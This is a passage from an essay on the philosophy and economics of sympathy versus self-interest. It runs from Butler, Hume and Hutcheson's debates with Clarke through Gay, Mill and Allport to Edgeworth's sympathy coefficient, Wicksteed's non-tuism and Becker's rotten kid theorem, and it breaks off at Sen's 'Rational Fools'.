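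Butler concludes that benevolence is no more opposed to self-interest than ambition is. If a benevolent man and an ambitious man both succeed, they enjoy their success equally. If both fail, the benevolent man at least has the satisfaction of having tried to do good. Butler accepts that the same reasoning makes hatred as disinterested as benevolence, since a man who enjoys his enemy's ruin must already have wanted it. To be sympathetic, a desire must therefore be for the other person's good as well as disinterested.

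### Sober's objection

Sober (1992) argues that, contrary to what many philosophers have thought, this argument does not refute *hedonism*, the form of psychological egoism according to which each person's only ultimate desire is to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Butler's premises concern what people want but don't address why they want it, which is what hedonism tries to explain. Even if nobody could enjoy a thing without first wanting it, people might still want it because they expect to enjoy it.

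Suppose a man who has no interest in football moves to a town where everyone follows the local team. He sees how much his neighbours enjoy its victories and starts going to matches, hoping to share that enjoyment. After a season he wants the team to win, and its victories delight him. He could not have had this pleasure without wanting the team to win, as Butler says, but he acquired that desire for the sake of the pleasure.

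Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, places the gap in Butler's argument between its first and second halves. The pleasure comes after the desire, but the expectation of pleasure may come before the desire and produce it. The daughter might therefore want her father to recover because she expects his recovery to make her happy. Butler's argument shows that she wants him to recover, but not that she wants it for his sake.

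The Scottish judge Lord Kames had tried to rule this out in 1751. He argued that doing a kind deed will not please me unless I desire to do it, so I cannot expect pleasure from it until I have the desire. The expectation therefore cannot produce the desire. Tilley judges this argument unsound. The football supporter is a counterexample, because he expected to enjoy the victories before he cared about them, since he expected to start caring.

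Some pleasures do not depend on a prior desire. Tilley mentions a cool breeze and a colourful sunset, which can please people who had not been wanting either. A hedonist could say that other people's happiness pleases us in the same way, and that we then promote it to get more of the pleasure. Butler would have to show that this pleasure depends on a prior desire, as the pleasure of food does.

Tilley still finds a use for Butler's argument, because it blocks an inference that leads many people to hedonism, from the fact that someone enjoys helping to the conclusion that she helps for the enjoyment. Butler could have asked Lincoln, who said he rescued the piglets for his own peace of mind, why their drowning would have troubled him if he did not already care about them or the sow. A reviewer of Tilley's paper suggested that Butler may have been offering the best explanation of our pleasures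 rather than a proof. On this reading, Butler can explain why some things please us more than others by our different desires, while hedonism explains it poorly. Such an argument could count against hedonism without having to rule it out.

### Hume's and Smith's replies to the selfish theory

David Hume followed Butler and Francis Hutcheson in rejecting the theory that all affection is self-love. In Appendix II of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he distinguishes two versions of this theory. Cynics think that all kindness is pretence, while Epicurus and Hobbes thought that friendship can be sincere but is self-love in another form.

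Hume gives several cases against the second version. A mother ruins her health nursing a sick child, and when the child's death releases her from the work, she dies of grief. A man mourns a friend who needed his protection and could do nothing for him in return. We want our friends to do well even if absence or death will keep us from sharing in their good fortune. Animals are also kind to one another and to us, and nobody supposes that they are calculating some subtle advantage.

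The mother and the mourner are good evidence against instrumental alignment, since each has been relieved of a burden and is worse off for it. They are weaker evidence against constitutive alignment, because if the child's life was part of the mother's own good, self-interest can explain her grief as well as concern can. The friend whose good fortune we will never share is a harder case for the selfish theory, because we can expect no pleasure from seeing it.

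Hume also argues that his explanation is simpler. Hunger makes us seek food directly, and only afterwards can the pleasure of eating become a second reason to eat. Praise pleases a vain man because he already wants it. Hume thinks the desire for a friend's happiness could work the same way. Because we want the friend to be happy, the friend's happiness becomes part of our own good, and we then pursue it both out of benevolence and for our own enjoyment. He compares explaining a man's grief by obscure calculations of self-interest to explaining the movement of a loaded wagon by tiny wheels and springs. A hedonist can answer that a theory with one ultimate desire is simpler than a theory with several.

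In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume had explained how one person's feelings affect another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we first form an idea of what someone else is feeling, and the imagination then turns that idea into a fainter version of the feeling itself. In the section *Of Compassion*, Hume treats the desire for the happiness of people we love as an original instinct, whereas he thinks pity, which we feel even for strangers, depends on other affections and a particular turn of the imagination.

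Shared feeling can give us an interest in a stranger's relief, because the stranger's distress has become painful to us. But shared feeling weakens with distance. The encyclopedia's example is an American who is more upset by an earthquake in Los Angeles than by one in China, though equally safe from both. Hume thought that moral approval should not weaken this way, and that we need an impartial point of view to correct for distance.

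Adam Smith opens *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) with a claim that could be read as a statement of constitutive alignment. However selfish people may be, he says, something in their nature makes the happiness of others necessary to them, although they gain nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it. Smith does not say that people desire the happiness of others for the sake of that pleasure, although a hedonist might take the exception as a concession.

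In Part VII, Smith denies that sympathy is a selfish principle. It could be called selfish because we sympathise by imagining ourselves in another person's situation, but Smith answers that we also imagine being that person. When he consoles a father who has lost his only son, he considers what he would suffer if he really were the father, not what he, Adam Smith, would suffer if he had a son who died. A man can likewise sympathise with a woman in childbirth, although he knows he will never go through it himself.

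This is a better reply to Hobbes than Butler's, because it also applies to the account of pity in *Leviathan*. If pity always came from imagining that a similar calamity might happen to oneself, no man could pity a woman in labour. Hobbes could say that the man is thinking of pain in general, which he might well suffer, but that would not explain why he attends to her situation in particular.

Smith's argument does not show, however, that the man wants to help the woman for her own sake. Smith uses "sympathy" for sharing any feeling, and imagining someone else's pain can itself be painful. A man who vividly imagines her suffering might fetch a doctor only to relieve his own distress. In that case, he would be just as satisfied to leave the house and think about something else, if that made him feel better.

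### Whether every desire is like hunger

If every desire were ultimately a desire to feel satisfied, hedonism would follow from the nature of desire. Richard Kraut's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism sets out an argument for this that draws on Plato's dialogues. Its premises are that a desire motivates every action and that all desires work like hunger. On this view, a hungry man wants food only as a means to feeling full. Likewise, if I give you a present because I think you will like it, I want your pleasure only as a means to the satisfaction of seeing you pleased.

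Kraut rejects the second premise, citing parents who arrange for their children to be provided for after the parents die. Such parents may give up things they need, and they get little satisfaction even from making the arrangements, because the arrangements may not work. They want the world to be a certain way after their death, whereas hunger, as Kraut describes it, is a desire for a certain state of one's own mind.

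Butler and Hume would not accept even this account of hunger. They thought that hunger is a desire for food, and that the pleasure of eating depends on that desire. A pill that took away the feeling of hunger without providing any nourishment would, on Kraut's description, give a hungry man what he was really after, but on Butler's it would remove his desire for food without satisfying it.

A hedonist can still say that the parent acts for the small satisfaction of having made the provisions. If the sacrifice is smaller than that satisfaction, nothing in the parent's behaviour refutes this. But this claim about why this parent acts needs evidence. The nature of desire does not guarantee it, since one can coherently desire something one will never experience.

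### Whether constitutive alignment presupposes concern

Suppose a woman's son is at sea. A forged letter reporting that he is safe would please her as much as a true one, as long as she believed it. If her good is only the pleasure, the forgery serves her interest as well as his safety would. But Butler says that the natural love of our neighbour finds its gratification in "the actual accomplishment" of the neighbour's good. On his account, the forged letter would make the mother feel, wrongly, that she had got what she wanted.

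Her gladness at a true report is part of her good, but we can still ask why her son's safety makes her glad. Butler and Hume would say she is glad because she already wants him to be safe. If so, the alignment definition is circular as an account of what concern is, since it explains her concern for her son by an interest she has only because she is concerned for him.

We can avoid the circle by supposing that another's happiness can please someone who had no prior desire for it, as a breeze can. Imagine an office worker who enjoys being among happy colleagues in this way. Their happiness is part of his enjoyment, so he meets the constitutive version of the definition. When a colleague falls into a long depression, he can try to help her or move to a more cheerful office. He moves because it is easier. The definition counts him as sympathetic to her until then, which suggests that it is too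 broad.

Perhaps the definition should require that nobody else's happiness could replace his colleague's. Suppose he is attached to her in particular, and a drug would end the attachment. If he cares only about his own pleasure, he has every reason to take the drug when her depression begins to weigh on him. If he refuses because she would then have nobody to look after her, his own pleasure does not explain his concern for her.

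If a person's good consists in pleasure, the constitutive version can also be too narrow, as the parent who provides for the distant future shows. If it consists instead in getting what one wants, the children's prosperity might benefit the parent even after death, and the parent would then meet the definition. But their prosperity would benefit the parent only because the parent had wanted it, so the definition would again depend on the concern it was supposed to explain.

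None of this refutes hedonism, since people might still want others to be happy only for the pleasure they themselves get from it. But if some people want others to fare well for those others' sake, their pleasure in others' happiness is a result of their sympathy rather than the sympathy itself.

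## Hutcheson's garden argument and the growth of concern out of interest

Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who later taught at Glasgow, argued a year before Butler published his sermons that we do not love people the way we love farmland. His critic John Clarke replied that self-interest could explain everything Hutcheson had described. In 1731 the clergyman John Gay proposed that people first value others for their usefulness and then come to love them for themselves.

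### The friend and the fruitful field

Hutcheson made the comparison in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). He says that if we had no sense of good apart from our own advantage, we would feel much the same about "a fruitful Field" or a comfortable house as about a generous friend, since all benefit us. We would also care no more for a person in a distant country who could never affect us than for the mountains of Peru when we have no stake in the Spanish trade.

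Hutcheson says the same about harm. If we thought only of our losses, we would resent treachery no more than "a Blast, or Mildew". A grower who loses half his crop to mildew and half to a partner's fraud suffers equal losses, but he is indignant only about the fraud.

Hutcheson explains the difference by intentions. A field does not know that it feeds us, while a friend tries to benefit us and delights in our happiness. Even when two men do us the same service, we feel differently about one who acts out of love than about one who acts for gain or under constraint.

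This explains why we admire a friend, but sympathy does not depend on admiration. People feel for a sick baby, who has never tried to do anyone any good. Tilley (2016) points out in *Hutcheson's Theological Objection to Egoism* that the first section of Hutcheson's treatise on virtue concerns what people value, and only the second concerns what they desire. In the second, Hutcheson separates esteem from benevolence, saying that a parent can have great benevolence towards a grown child whose conduct he despises.

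### A villain, a garden and a partnership

Nothing makes us love people as effectively as their kindness to us. One could infer that we love them, like useful objects, out of self-interest. Hutcheson gives two replies, which Tilley (2019), in *Francis Hutcheson and John Clarke on Desire and Self-Interest*, sets out premise by premise. The bribery argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we love generous people only because loving them pays, we would love a terrible villain if someone paid us enough to do it.
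2. No payment could make us love a villain. It could buy only services, or a pretence of love.
3. Therefore, we do not love generous people only because it pays.

The garden argument follows directly:

1. If we love generous people only for what they give us, as we love a field or garden, we will stop loving them once they have nothing more to give.
2. We do not stop loving a friend who has ruined himself by helping us.
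3. Therefore, we do not love generous people only for what they give us.

The garden argument tests whether we care about a friend apart from what he gives us. Once the friend is ruined, he can no longer give us anything, but he can still fare well or badly, and we still care which. Hutcheson admits that people often keep a kind of gratitude towards objects that are no longer useful, but he attributes this to a poetic habit of imagining that the objects are alive.

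He also discusses a "Conjunction of Interest", which is very close to alignment. In his example, several merchants pool everything they own and one of them goes abroad to manage the stock, so they all share in his gains and losses. Hutcheson doubts that any parent would say the merchants' concern for their partner is the same affection as love for a child. A contract joins the merchants' interests, but nothing comparable joins a parent's interests to a child's, since the parent does not feel hungry when the child does. The child's hunger pains the parent only because the parent loves the child. Hutcheson concludes that the love comes first and creates the shared interest, much as Butler would argue about pleasure in a neighbour's good.

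Hutcheson considers the reply that we love our children because they are parts of ourselves. He says that if this means only that their bodies came from ours, we would be just as fond of a maggot that bred in our blood.

### Clarke's distinction between delight and desire

John Clarke, master of the grammar school in Hull, answered Hutcheson in *The Foundation of Morality in Theory and Practice Considered* (1726). Clarke, a hedonist, begins his reply to the bribery argument by distinguishing two meanings of "love", delight in someone's welfare and a desire to do them good. He agrees that the delight is disinterested. It is like the pleasure of smelling a rose, which we do not feel in order to gain something. But psychological egoism is a claim about desires, so a feeling that no bribe can produce is not evidence against it. Hutcheson needs to show that no bribe could make us *want to help*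 a villain.

Clarke then points out that people earn a bribe by what they do. Others can't see a desire to help, and the desire alone gains a person nothing, so an egoist expects people to want to help when they think helping will benefit them. Suppose someone offers a nurse £10,000 to carry medicine to a murderer she loathes, who lives in the next street. She will probably want to deliver it. Tilley doubts that anyone would lack even a faint desire to do so, and notes that Hutcheson's own theory implies that everyone would have one, since it holds that we always have some desire for what we think will benefit us. So if we replace "love" with "want to help", the second premise of the bribery argument looks false.

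Clarke accepts that hearty concern for a friend often outlasts any prospect of further favours. But a man who helps a ruined friend may still hope for other benefits, such as the pleasure of gratitude, his neighbours' applause or a reward from God. To rule these out, Hutcheson would have to say that we would want to help the friend even if we expected no benefit at all, not even pleasure. Egoists deny this, so, as Tilley says, he cannot use it as a premise against them.

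Clarke also reverses Hutcheson's account of parents. He finds it "clear as Sun-shine" that we first take pleasure in our children's happiness and want them to be happy as a result. Tilley thinks introspection cannot decide between the two accounts.

The same distinction weakens another of Hutcheson's examples, a trader who has settled abroad with all his family and will never return. His interests no longer depend on his native country, but he would surely rather hear that it was prospering than that an invader had devastated it. Clarke could grant this and say that the good news pleases the trader as a rose does. This would not show that he desires his country's good apart from that pleasure.

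### The wager and the dying father

Hutcheson took these objections seriously. His *Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions* (1728) includes a "publick Sense" among the human senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson*, he defines it as a settled tendency in us to enjoy other people's happiness and to be troubled when they suffer. He and Clarke therefore agreed that this pleasure is natural, but disagreed about whether we want other people to be happy for the sake of that pleasure. Hutcheson argued that we do not, both in the *Essay* and in the third edition of the *Inquiry* (1729).

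One of Hutcheson's new arguments concerns a bet. In Tilley's version, Maude bets Ralph a large sum that Paul will be happy until a certain date. Paul is so honest that they can settle the bet by asking him. Maude now wants Paul to be happy, but Hutcheson says nobody would approve of her desire as virtuous. If egoism were true, everyone who wanted another person to be happy would want it as Maude does, as a means to their own benefit, and we would have no reason to approve of their desire more than hers.

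Tilley replies that an egoist can explain the difference. Perhaps people approve of others because, in everyday life, they wrongly think others are less self-interested than Maude. Or perhaps they approve of self-interested kindness when it has become automatic and uncalculated, because society benefits from encouraging it.

Hutcheson also imagines that a friend is in misery and God offers either to end the misery or to erase our memory of it. Either would relieve our own distress, so if we wanted only that relief, we would not care which we got. But most of us would choose to end the misery. Tilley thinks this may be Hutcheson's strongest argument, but he notes that deciding to forget would itself be painful, because we would know we were leaving our friend to suffer. God could remove that pain too, but we would then be so unlike ourselves that, in Tilley's view, nobody could reliably predict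 what we would choose.

In a similar case, God tells a good man that he is about to cease to exist, and lets him choose in his last instant whether his children will be happy or miserable. Hutcheson expects him to care as much as he ever did. He contrasts this with annuities, which pay an income until the holder dies and so are worth less the sooner death is expected. Suppose a father gets 10 units of pleasure a year from his children's happiness. Ten more years are worth 100 units to him, and a few more minutes are worth almost nothing. If he wanted their happiness only for the pleasure, his desire for it should shrink as death approached, but dying parents do not usually lose interest in their children.

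Tilley thinks his reply to the case of God's offer also works here, since the father would find it painful to choose misery for his children even if he had only an instant to feel the pain. That would explain his choice, but it explains less convincingly why parents with only days to live, and no such choice to make, care as much as before.

Tilley concludes, somewhat tentatively, that egoism withstands all the arguments by Hutcheson that he examines. Each argument, once repaired, needs a premise that egoists can reasonably reject. He suspects that introspection and thought experiments cannot settle the matter without scientific evidence.

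### Bribes and wagers against the alignment definition

The alignment definition is easier to refute than egoism. Hutcheson needs only one case of aligned interest without sympathy to refute it, whereas refuting egoism requires him to show that somebody has an ultimate desire for another person's good.

Maude's bet is such a case. It avoids the doubt about whether a crop has any wellbeing, and Maude will be paid for Paul's happiness rather than for his work or help. An egoist can agree that she is not sympathetic. On Tilley's reading, Clarke accepted that we ordinarily call a deed benevolent when its ultimate motive is the pleasure we take in other people's happiness. Maude wants the money, so even Clarke could distinguish her from a kind person. So even if egoism is true, instrumental alignment is not enough for sympathy.

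Clarke's reply to the bribery argument helps egoism but makes things worse for the alignment definition. Suppose someone promises us £1,000 for every year in which a certain murderer is healthy and contented. As Clarke would predict, we now want the murderer to thrive, and we might spend up to £1,000 a year on his doctors. The alignment definition implies that we have become sympathetic to him, but we would be glad of his good health only because of the money. We would desire his welfare without feeling the love that Hutcheson said could not be bought.

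These cases do not refute the constitutive version. Clarke says we take pleasure directly in other people's happiness, and this pleasure is constitutive alignment. Hutcheson's main objection is that love must come before the pleasure, but Clarke denies this.

### Gay, Hartley and Mill on acquired concern

Hutcheson thought that concern for others came from an instinct. Gay, in a 1731 dissertation on the principle of virtue, argued that calling it an instinct explained nothing, and that experience could produce the same concern out of self-love. Lustila (2017), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, argues that Gay was the first utilitarian, because he made universal happiness the aim of moral action. On Lustila's account, Gay held that we develop benevolent motives by associating the idea of our own happiness with the idea of other people's happiness.

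Gay's model was the love of money. A man first wants money for what it will buy. Money and enjoyment come together so often that he links them in his mind, and eventually the thought of money pleases him even when he has nothing to buy. He may end up hoarding money he will never spend. Gay thought most of our aims work like this. We stop at a familiar good, which he called a "resting place", without tracing it back to our own happiness, and in time we forget that we ever wanted it for anything else. The Epicureans who appealed to habit had said something similar about friendship.

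The physician David Hartley developed the idea much further. In the preface to *Observations on Man* (1749), he says he began to study association after hearing that Gay thought it could explain all our intellectual pleasures and pains. Hartley noticed that children have most of their pleasures in company, so they come to link other people's enjoyment with their own. He thought a desire to help could grow from such links until it involved no thought of gain and was completely disinterested. Gay, by contrast, regarded his resting places as substitutes for private happiness, which remained everyone's ultimate end.

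John Stuart Mill returned to money in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money, he says, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but many people come to want to possess it more than to use it. It was once a means to their happiness and has become part of it. Mill used the comparison to explain how people come to want virtue for its own sake. It could equally explain how they come to want a friend to be well, in which case instrumental alignment would turn into constitutive alignment.

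But the miser is an odd model for sympathy. He wants to have his money, as Aristotle's wine lover wants to have wine, but he doesn't want the money itself to fare well. A person who grew attached to a friend in the same way might want only to keep him close, even when he would be better off elsewhere. To explain sympathy, the theory must say that we link our happiness with the friend's wellbeing and not just with his presence. We could make that link because a friend who is ill or miserable is usually less help and worse company.

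The theory also weakens Hutcheson's contrast between friends and gardens. If we grow attached to whatever has benefited us, we should stay fond of fields that have become barren as well as friends who have been ruined. Hutcheson himself thought that we love our native country partly because we associate its fields and woods with the pleasures of our youth. A farmer may refuse to sell a worn-out field where he used to work with his father, but it doesn't follow that he is concerned for the soil.

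The miser also seems to be making a mistake, since he would do better to spend his money. This raises the worry that people might stop caring about an old friend once they realised that their concern was left over from the friend's past usefulness. Mill had reason to take this worry seriously. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he describes a breakdown in his youth and says that a habit of analysis tends to wear away feelings that rest on association. But while a miser who sees that he will never spend his money loses his original reason for wanting it, someone who learns how she came to care about her friend gains no reason to think the friend's pain is less bad for the friend.

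### Whether acquired motives become independent

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. In his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after he has become a rich banker, and a mother who at first resents her baby may look after it only because she fears gossip or the law. Years later she may be devoted to the child, even if the child has become a disgrace and a drain on her.

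The philosopher Michael Slote thought that psychologists might find the opposite. In *An Empirical Basis for Psychological Egoism* (1964), he relied on behaviourist theories of learning, which hold that we start with a few basic drives, such as hunger and thirst, and acquire all our other motives through their association with satisfying those drives. If helping people has regularly brought a child food and comfort, the child will come to want to help even without them. But conditioning usually wears off when the rewards stop, as when a dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell eventually stops because food never follows. Slote suggested that if our concern for others would also fade without such rewards, it still depends on selfish drives, and egoism may be true.

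Few psychologists now think that a handful of bodily drives can explain all human motives. Even if Slote's prediction were correct, we would learn from it only what keeps a motive going, not what the motive is for. A violinist who went without proper sleep for months might lose all interest in music, but that would not mean she had been playing in order to sleep.

### A marriage that began with an income

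Suppose Ruth marries Martin for his salary, which gives her an extra £40,000 a year. When he catches pneumonia, she nurses him carefully, because they lose money every week he is off work. Her position is the same as the farmer's. Over the next twelve years, most of what she enjoys happens when Martin is well and cheerful, and eventually his illnesses upset her before she has thought about money. Then a stroke ends his career and leaves him with no pension. Looking after him costs her £15,000 a year in lost wages, and she would be better off if she left, but she stays and nurses him for years.

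Hutcheson described another way Ruth's concern could have grown. He thought nobody can decide to love someone for a reward, but a person who would gain by loving someone can turn her attention to his good qualities, and will come to love him if she finds some. Martin's salary may have given Ruth a reason to look for his good qualities.

In the middle years of the marriage, Ruth probably has both motives. Hutcheson compares such motives to two forces acting on one body, and measures someone's benevolence by the good they would have done with no prospect of gain. If Ruth nurses Martin through an illness for 14 hours a day, and would have nursed him for 10 if his salary had not been at stake, her benevolence accounts for the 10. Hutcheson admits that we can rarely know such figures. The stroke gives better evidence because it separates the two motives.

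The instrumental version of the alignment definition implies that Ruth sympathised with Martin on their wedding day and stopped when he lost his salary, but most people would say nearly the reverse.

She could still have a selfish reason to nurse him. She may want the neighbours' approval or be afraid of feeling guilty, as Clarke would suggest. Or she may be acting from habit, with no aim. We could test for habit by having a doctor tell her that the massage she gives Martin every evening is harming him. If she wants him to be well, she will stop at once, whereas a habit would be harder to break. But she would also stop if she wanted the neighbours' approval.

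Suppose, however, that Ruth now has an ultimate desire for Martin to fare well. Her interest in his salary may have caused this concern, but that does not make the concern an interest in his salary or in anything else she might gain. If the interest produced the concern, the two are distinct, and here the concern has outlasted the interest. Even if Slote is right that her devotion would fade after six years without reward, she is still concerned for Martin in the fifth year.

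The distinction also applies to inborn motives. An inborn tendency to help others could be a desire for their good or only a desire for the pleasure of seeing them happy. We could not tell which by knowing whether the tendency came from God, as Hutcheson believed, or from natural selection.

A defender of the alignment definition could amend it to say that A is sympathetic to B whenever B's wellbeing serves A's interest or once did. This would include Ruth after the stroke, but also a trader who grew rich because a supplier stayed healthy and who hasn't thought about the supplier since they stopped doing business. It would also leave out people whose concern comes before any benefit. Hutcheson reports that mothers say their affection is strong from the start, when the baby has done nothing for them. A man who pulls an unknown child out of a river has never gained anything from that child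 either. Followers of Gay could say that he learned to care about people he knew and then extended this to strangers. That may be true, but the child's wellbeing would still never have served his interest.

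## Economists' formulas for sympathy since 1881

Hutcheson compared benevolence and self-interest to two forces acting on one body. A century and a half later, economists began writing formulas for what a person with both motives tries to maximise. To write such a formula, they had to specify exactly how another person's good enters into one's aims, which the word "aligned" leaves open. But the same formula may fit both a sympathetic person and a selfish one.

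### Edgeworth's coefficient of effective sympathy

The Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), started from the principle that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest", but he did not think this was true of all real people. A pure egoist gives other people's happiness no weight, and a pure utilitarian gives it the same weight as his own. Edgeworth placed people between the two for whom others' happiness "counts for a fraction".

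In a footnote he put this fraction into a formula. Two people, X and Y, are bargaining. X's own utility is P and Y's is Π. If X sympathises with Y's interests, then in his calmer moments he tries to maximise not P but

P + λΠ

Edgeworth called λ the *coefficient of effective sympathy*. It is 0 for the agent of economic theory and 1 for the pure utilitarian. Y also has a coefficient, μ, and tries to maximise Π + μP. Edgeworth thought that such sympathy already influenced agreements within families and might one day influence political ones.

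Edgeworth held that sympathy shortens the *contract curve*, the set of agreements that the parties cannot change without making one of them worse off. Suppose X and Y have 100 to divide, and each one's utility is the logarithm of their share, so that going from 10 to 20 is worth as much to either as going from 40 to 80. If both are selfish, every division is on the curve, because any change hurts one of them. Now suppose both coefficients of sympathy are one half, meaning that each counts the other's utility half as much as their own. X would most like to keep 66.7 and leave Y with 33.3, and Y would most like the reverse. A division of 90 to 10 is no longer on the curve, because both would prefer X to give Y some of the 90. The curve now contains only the divisions that give X between 33.3 and 66.7. If both coefficients are 1, they agree on 50 each.

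Edgeworth also saw why weak sympathy is hard to detect. He says that near the contract curve the two parties' self-interests cancel out, so even weak sympathy can have a noticeable effect, just as weak magnetic forces show up once the earth's magnetism is neutralised. For a similar reason, the second farmer's slight concern for her plants could show only at a price just above 60.

### An aunt and a landlord

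*Mathematical Psychics* also contains a formula for alignment without sympathy. Edgeworth imagines that Y agrees to a change because he will gain whenever X does. Y's utility might be a fixed multiple of X's, though Edgeworth admits that this is not "a very practicable condition". Y needs no coefficient of sympathy, because his own utility already rises with X's.

Sympathy and a financial stake can lead people to make the same choices. Suppose Nadia runs a café. Her aunt has no money in it, but she counts each pound that Nadia gains as worth 50p to herself, so her coefficient is one half. Nadia's landlord cares only about his own income, but the lease gives him 50p for every pound that Nadia takes home. If a new oven would let Nadia take home another £1,000, her aunt and her landlord would each pay up to £500 towards it. If we watched them make other decisions about the café, we would conclude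 that both were maximising their income from other sources plus half of Nadia's.

Then a hotel in another town offers Nadia a job that would make her £1,000 better off, but she needs £300 to move. Another tenant is ready to take over the café on the same terms. The aunt gives her the £300, because half of £1,000 is more than £300. The landlord gives nothing, because his rent will be the same whether Nadia goes or stays.

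The landlord was maximising P throughout, with λ at 0, and his P included the rent. The aunt's P falls by £300 when she pays for the move. Under Edgeworth's formula, she is sympathetic because she aims at something besides her own utility, even though Nadia's good does not increase that utility. The alignment definition gets both cases wrong, since it makes the landlord sympathetic while Nadia has the café and gives no reason to call the aunt sympathetic.

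### Wicksteed on disregarding the other party

A person who bargains without sympathy need not be selfish. The English economist Philip Wicksteed made this point in 1910, in a passage that appears in Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on “non-tuism” in economic relations (1910)*. He thought economic relations were distinguished by "non-tuism", a word he formed from the Latin *tu*, "you", rather than by egoism. People who trade disregard the other party's good, but they may be trading to benefit themselves or a third party. He said that the claim that business ignores altruistic impulses is as true, and as false, as the claim that it ignores egoistic ones.

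Suppose a woman buys blankets for a homeless shelter. She bargains the mill down to its lowest price, without considering the owner's profits, because every pound she saves buys more blankets. Her coefficient towards the owner is 0, but she isn't doing it for herself. In another passage, from Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on how impersonal economic relations help others (1910)*, Wicksteed describes trade as a system in which people serve one another's immediate purposes to achieve their own ultimate purposes, whatever those may be.

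The buyer may also need the mill to stay in business, since no other mill sells blankets so cheaply. She then has a reason to want its owner to prosper, but the reason is neither self-interest nor sympathy with him. Similarly, a farmer who gives his whole harvest to a food bank is generous, but he cares no more about the wheat for its own sake than a farmer who sells it. An ordinary farmer's care for his wheat therefore differs from sympathy because the wheat's health is a means to something else, not because the care is selfish.

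### Becker's rotten kid theorem

The Chicago economist Gary Becker, in *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974), put other people's welfare inside a person's utility function. In his definition, one person cares about another if the first person's utility depends on the second person's welfare. Instead of Edgeworth's P and Π, Becker has a single function:

U = U(x₁, x₂)

Here x₁ is the person's own consumption and x₂ is the other person's. If U rises with x₂, the person will give up some consumption to increase the other's. If U falls as x₂ rises, the person is envious and may spend money to make the other worse off.

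Becker used this function to argue that one caring person can make a whole family behave unselfishly. He called this result the *rotten kid theorem*, a name he credits to the economist Robert Barro's family. Suppose a parent earns 100 and a selfish child earns 40. The parent's coefficient of sympathy is one half, and utility is again the logarithm of consumption. The parent therefore wants the child to have a third of the family's 140, or 46.7, and gives the child 6.7.

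The child can now turn down a shift at work to repair the parent's van, which would cost him 10 and gain the parent 40. He cares nothing for the parent, but he repairs the van because the family would then have 170 instead of 140, and his third of 170 would be 56.7.

| | Child earns | Parent earns | Gift | Child ends with | Parent ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child refuses | 40 | 100 | 6.7 | 46.7 | 93.3 |
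| Child helps, parent adjusts the gift | 30 | 140 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 113.3 |
| Child helps, gift already fixed | 30 | 140 | 6.7 | 36.7 | 133.3 |

The child would also take any other action that raised the family's total income, even if it reduced his own earnings at first. Becker concludes that enough love in one member leads the others to "act as if they too loved everyone". An economist inferring the child's sympathy from his behaviour would find that he values the parent's money equally with his own, although his true coefficient is 0. By that measure, the selfish child would seem more sympathetic than the parent.

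The parent's concern also works as insurance. If illness cuts the child's earnings from 40 to 20, the family has 120 and the parent raises the gift to 20. The child ends with 40, a loss of 6.7 instead of 20.

Under the alignment definition, this child is sympathetic because he gets richer when the parent does. Fixing the gift at 6.7 before he decides about the van separates his interest from the parent's. He would then have 36.7 if he helped and 46.7 if he refused, so he refuses. The parent is worse off too, with 93.3 instead of the 113.3 that a flexible gift would have produced.

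The refusal alone does not prove that the child has no sympathy. A child whose coefficient was one half would also refuse, because losing 10 matters more to someone with 46.7 than half of what gaining 40 is worth to someone with 93.3. With these figures, the child helps only if his coefficient is above about 0.68.

### Where the theorem fails

The theorem needs more than a loving parent, and Bergstrom (2005) makes its assumptions explicit in a simple proof in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*. The children care only about their own consumption. They choose first, and the parent then decides on the gifts. The parent gives something to every child and sets the gifts so that each child's total consumption rises with family income. Each child's consumption then depends only on family income, so each child wants that income to be as high as possible.

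The result can fail to hold if the parent gives nothing. Suppose the child earns 60 instead of 40. He already has more than a third of the family's 160, so the parent makes no gift. An act that cost him 10 and gained the parent 20 would raise the total to 170, but a third of that is only 56.7, so he would rather keep his 60.

Theodore Bergstrom had earlier shown, in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), that the theorem can also fail when children care about what they do as well as what they consume. He found the most general condition under which it holds. Each child's utility must have the form

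uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

Here *a* stands for everything the family members do, and xᵢ for what child *i* spends. The family's activities may change A, the amount each child gets out of a pound, but A must be the same for all the children. The activities may also please or annoy each child by a different amount, B, as long as B does not depend on the child's spending.

Children can exploit their parents' concern when A differs between them. Suppose a mother divides £100 between a daughter and a son in proportion to the enjoyment each gets from a pound. At first both get 1 unit per pound, so she gives them £50 each. The daughter then gives up a summer job, which costs the family £15, and with more free time she gets 1.2 units from each pound. The mother now gives her £46.40 of the remaining £85, which brings her 55.6 units of enjoyment, and gives her brother £38.60. The daughter gains from quitting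 because her mother gives a larger share to the child who enjoys each pound more, but her brother loses. If she had kept the job, the family could have given her £58 and him £42, and both would have been better off than they are after she quits.

Bergstrom lists other cases in which economists have found that the rotten kid theorem can fail, including when people choose between consuming now and later, and when families face all-or-nothing choices such as whether to move house or have a child. A son who expects help next year may spend everything this year. This resembles what James Buchanan called the Samaritan's dilemma, in which the prospect of charity encourages people to need it. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, observes that the economic theory of altruism therefore supports conflicting strategies. The theorem is a reason for the parent to wait and see what the child does,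 while the dilemma is a reason to set limits in advance.

In all these cases, the parent's concern stays the same while the child's interest comes to conflict with the family's. A child who cared about the others would have some reason not to act on that interest.

### Sen on sympathy and commitment

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen attacked the assumption that people always choose what is best for themselves. Peter and Schmid (2005) say in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that his argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of motive: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment.

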